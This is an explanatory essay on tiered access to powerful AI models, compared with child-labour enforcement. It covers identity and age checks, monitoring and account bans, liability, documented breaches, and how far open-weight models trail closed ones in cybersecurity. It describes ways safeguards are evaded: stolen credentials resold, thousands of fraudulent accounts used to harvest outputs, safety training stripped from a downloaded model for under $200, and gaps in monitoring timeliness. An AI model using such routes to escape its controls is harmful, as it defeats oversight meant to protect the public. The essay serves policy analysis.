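The 12% is a rough proxy from a company already under investigation, so the chance for an ordinary employer is probably much lower. At 1%, the expected fine under the present limit is only $160. But a real company also risks lost contracts, bad publicity and blocked shipments, and most managers wouldn't put a 13-year-old in a slaughterhouse at any price.

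A US Senate bill would raise the maximum fine to $160,350 per child, according to *CHILD Labor Section by Section 2026* from Senator Murray's office (2026). With the same 12% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be about $19,600, and even a 1.3% chance would cancel the $2,000 gain. *A Slap on the Wrist*, from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, notes that a company can already owe more than $117,000 for a single violation involving a defective consumer product. Raising fines is cheaper than hiring inspectors, but it deters only employers who can pay and who believe they might be caught.

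The usual sanction for misusing an AI model is losing the account. By the same calculation, this deters reputable firms very well but determined criminals hardly at all. If an extortionist can replace an account for $500, even a 90% chance of losing it costs only $450 on average, which is trivial next to a $100,000 ransom. A security firm that depends on the model might lose $1 million if its access ended, so a 1% chance of that costs it $10,000 on average. (These figures are also invented.) To work against criminals, monitoring has to interrupt the attack itself or lead to an arrest.

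### Identity checks

Persona, an outside company, carries out Anthropic's identity check, which normally takes less than five minutes. A check can fail because of a blurry photo or an expired document, so applicants get several attempts and can then ask a person to look at the case. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, and says it doesn't train its models on that data.

Matching a passport to a selfie confirms who applied for access, but not who later uses the account. An approved user can let someone else use it, or a thief can steal the login details. The login rules deal with the risk of stolen details.

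A convincing fake website can steal an ordinary one-time code, because the victim types it in and the thief uses it immediately. A phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key, signs a message that is valid only for the genuine site, so the fake site gets nothing it can use. For programs that call the model, Anthropic wants approved organisations to replace API keys with short-lived credentials tied to the program's own identity. It makes the remaining keys expire weekly, so a stolen one works for seven days at most.

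Seven days is still plenty of time to write an exploit. None of these measures stops an approved user from deliberately passing on the model's answers. Only monitoring or the employer could detect such sharing.

### Age checks and their error

Document checks can also establish age, but a company that serves millions of people may prefer to estimate it from a face. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six age-estimation programs. On a set of visa photographs, the best program's estimates were wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in a similar test ten years earlier. Errors were usually larger for women's faces than for men's. NIST has continued to test newer programs, so 3.1 years is a rough indication of the size of the errors, not the best current result.

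With an average error of three years, a program that estimates age from faces would put about 30% of 16-year-olds at 18 or over, assuming its errors follow a bell curve and it is right on average. A company can add a margin, for example by asking for documents from anyone whose estimated age is under 25. Only about 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass without documents, but about 85% of 21-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds would need them too.

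| Rule | 16-year-olds who pass on face alone | 21-year-olds sent to a document check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the estimate is 18 or over | about 30% | about 22% |
| Pass if the estimate is 25 or over | about 1% | about 85% |

Better software would improve both columns, but for any given program, moving the cut-off improves one at the expense of the other.

Australia tested age-checking tools before it barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. The government's trial covered more than 60 products from 48 providers. It found that companies could check ages privately and effectively, though no single method suited every service. In early results reported by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, face estimates fell within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. The law requires platforms to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and that accuracy is poor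 for this purpose, though decent for telling a 12-year-old from an adult.

This level of error may be acceptable for a companion chatbot, because an age limit that mainly protects the user can provide most of its benefit even if some underage users get past it.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A company that hosts an AI model can examine every request, while a labour inspector sees a workplace for a few hours, perhaps only once. The probability of detection, p, could therefore be much higher than in a meat plant.

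Anthropic's programme for security workers depends on software to flag suspicious activity and a person to then review the flag. Human review is important because a single request is often ambiguous. A reviewer may need to see a series of requests to tell whether an approved penetration tester has strayed outside the agreed target.

Where human review isn't possible, Anthropic has to rely on trust. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support human review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. This is slightly odd, because these are the customers for whom Anthropic keeps the fewest records. It makes sense only if Anthropic examined them carefully when it granted the exemptions.

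Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw an organisation's grant when it finds a problem. Narrowing is useful because a firm whose employee tested the wrong network could lose permission to attack live systems but keep the tools for analysing malware. Withdrawing the whole grant is harsh because it punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, much as the hot goods rule can stop the shipment of goods that no child helped make. But it gives an organisation a strong reason to supervise its staff.

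Monitoring also has to be quick. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The case is fair evidence that monitoring helps, since the campaign might otherwise have continued for months, but it also shows that an attacker can succeed before anyone closes the account.

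### Who answers for a breach

Labour law puts the duty on the party best placed to prevent the harm. An employer knows the worker, controls the machine and has money to pay a fine. In California, Adam's Law follows this model. It makes the chatbot company responsible for protecting children, and a child who chats for too long does not break the law.

The programmes for dangerous capabilities put most of the duty on the customer, who promises to follow the rules, must secure its accounts and loses access if it breaks the rules. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes impose no penalty on the company itself if it wrongly admits an attacker, though it may face bad publicity or a lawsuit. Governments can also intervene, as the US did with export controls in June 2026.

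A rule based on the age certificate would protect a developer deceived by a user if it had made a proper check and acted on warning signs, but not if it had ignored its own flags, as officials said Packers Sanitation did. This would be better than fining developers for every attacker they admit. Such fines would make developers check applicants more carefully, but developers would also turn away more honest people, because rejecting a freelancer costs them very little and admitting a criminal might cost them millions.

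An offender may also be out of legal reach. A hacker who misuses a model may live in a country that won't extradite anyone, whereas a meat plant stays where it is and its owner has assets that a US court can seize. If the hacker can't be reached, regulators can act only against the developer and whoever resold the access.

### Breaches so far

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights online. Meta could not get them back, whereas a company that hosts its model can at least close a user's account after a breach.

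People can also evade permissions by buying stolen access. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it had sued a group that used stolen customer credentials to reach its hosted AI services and then sold that access to others. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The customers whose credentials were stolen had passed whatever checks Microsoft made.

Fake accounts can also get around access rules on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't sell access in China, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. With that many accounts, an identity check at the lowest tier would probably have made this much more expensive, but it would also have inconvenienced millions of ordinary users.

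Age limits fail most often where a service just asks for a date of birth. Research that the British communications regulator Ofcom published in 2022 found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one registered as an adult's. When Britain began requiring stronger age checks for pornography in July 2025, people found ways past some of them within days.

These cases show that every kind of access control sometimes fails. They don't show how often, because nobody counts the intrusions that go unnoticed, and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they find. The failures also differ in seriousness. A teenager who gets into a chatbot for adults is one user, but if a model's weights leak, anyone with the right hardware can run it.

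### Privacy and appeals

Every check creates a record that someone could steal or misuse. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age, so their attempt to comply put them at risk.

Keeping such data with a specialist like Persona limits how many companies hold it, but also makes the specialist a more attractive target. Persona may use data from Anthropic's applicants to improve its own fraud prevention as well as to check identities. That is reasonable, but it goes a little beyond Anthropic's promise that it uses the data only to confirm who people are. Anthropic may also have to hand over records if it receives a valid legal demand, so a researcher who investigates government spyware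 might prefer to go without approval.

The Australian trial found that some providers were collecting or keeping more data than they needed because they thought regulators or the police might ask for it later. Clear rules on deletion would help. In many cases, the service only needs to know whether someone is over 18, and the checker can delete the document after answering.

Records of use are sensitive in a different way, because a hospital's requests to a security model may describe every unrepaired flaw in its network. Monitoring these requests protects the public, but anyone who stole the logs could use them to attack the hospital. This is the best argument for letting customers store the logs on systems they control, provided the developer can still examine suspicious requests.

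If Anthropic bans a user's Claude account, the user can appeal through a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team will investigate. The user must log in with the banned account to reach the form. An appeal like this is much quicker than a hearing before a judge, and it may be enough to correct a mistaken flag. But the team that hears the appeal works for the company that imposed the ban, and the user has no right to see the evidence or question a witness.

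There is a decent reason to keep evidence secret, since a full explanation would show attackers which requests trigger an alarm. An outside reviewer could still see the evidence in confidence. Such a review would be excessive for a student who loses a chatbot account, but it seems a modest protection for a firm that loses its main tool and several customers. The independent researcher among our four applicants may need it most, having no employer to argue the case.

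### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures depend on a host, so none of them works on a model whose weights anyone can download. Removing such a model's safety training is also cheap, and Toh and Jain cite a study that did so with a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. They add that an inspector who tests the published model learns little about later altered versions.

The further downloadable models lag behind restricted ones, the less they undermine the tiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in cybersecurity in the summer of 2026 by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that performed similarly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate from October for GLM-5.3.

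| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, the same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, a 32-step attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI (an index of cybersecurity ability) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, ECI (an index of general ability) | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

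The best current estimate of the gap in cybersecurity is therefore six to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap appears to have narrowed in AISI's newer figure, but the October estimate uses a different test, so we can't tell whether it has widened again since the summer.

The gap also depends on the type of test. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. The simulated attack, "The Last Ones", requires a model to get through a network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 fell further behind on this longer test. AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also doesn't know whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

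Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and also found a wide gap between it and frontier US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

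If a lag of six or seven months continues, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, would appear in about May or June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A developer can also choose to delay a release. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work.

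### Do tiers only hamper honest users?

A restriction does little good if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Critics of tiers can therefore argue that the rules slow down defenders, who follow them, without slowing down attackers.

AISI's tests support part of this argument. Safeguards on the open models hardly interfered with its testing, and the models were cheaper to run than Claude. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

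Open weights can help defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

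The critics are right about anything an open model already does well. But their conclusion doesn't follow for the strongest models, because the open models attackers can download are months behind the restricted models defenders use. During those months, defenders can find flaws that the attackers' models would miss. Who is right about the strongest models then depends on whether defenders repair enough of those flaws before open models catch up.

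Suppose a restricted model reveals a flaw that affects 10,000 organisations, and an open model able to find the same flaw appears six months later. If half of the remaining organisations install the repair every two months, 1,250 are still exposed when the open model arrives. If it takes a year for half of them to act, about 7,070 are still exposed. The delay is the same in both cases, but it protects 8,750 organisations in the first and only about 2,930 in the second. (The numbers are invented, and some organisations would have repaired the flaw anyway.)

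There is good evidence that defenders used the time to search. Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by October 2026. Anthropic also funded repairs. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and in August announced $35 million in credits for its models, partly to help volunteers who maintain widely used software fix flaws and automate the work. These figures measure discoveries and spending, not how many flaws were repaired. A flaw that someone has found but not repaired is still open to attack, and attackers may be more likely to exploit it if the report leaks.

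Attackers can learn where a flaw was from a published repair, as with the patches from Claude Security. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but hadn't yet sent them to users as an update.

This weakens the case for delay, since a six-month lead in finding flaws can disappear as soon as the repairs become public. The lead would be more valuable if updates reached users faster. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital may have to test an update on equipment that patients are using and wait for a quiet night to install it, so it especially needs the repair early.
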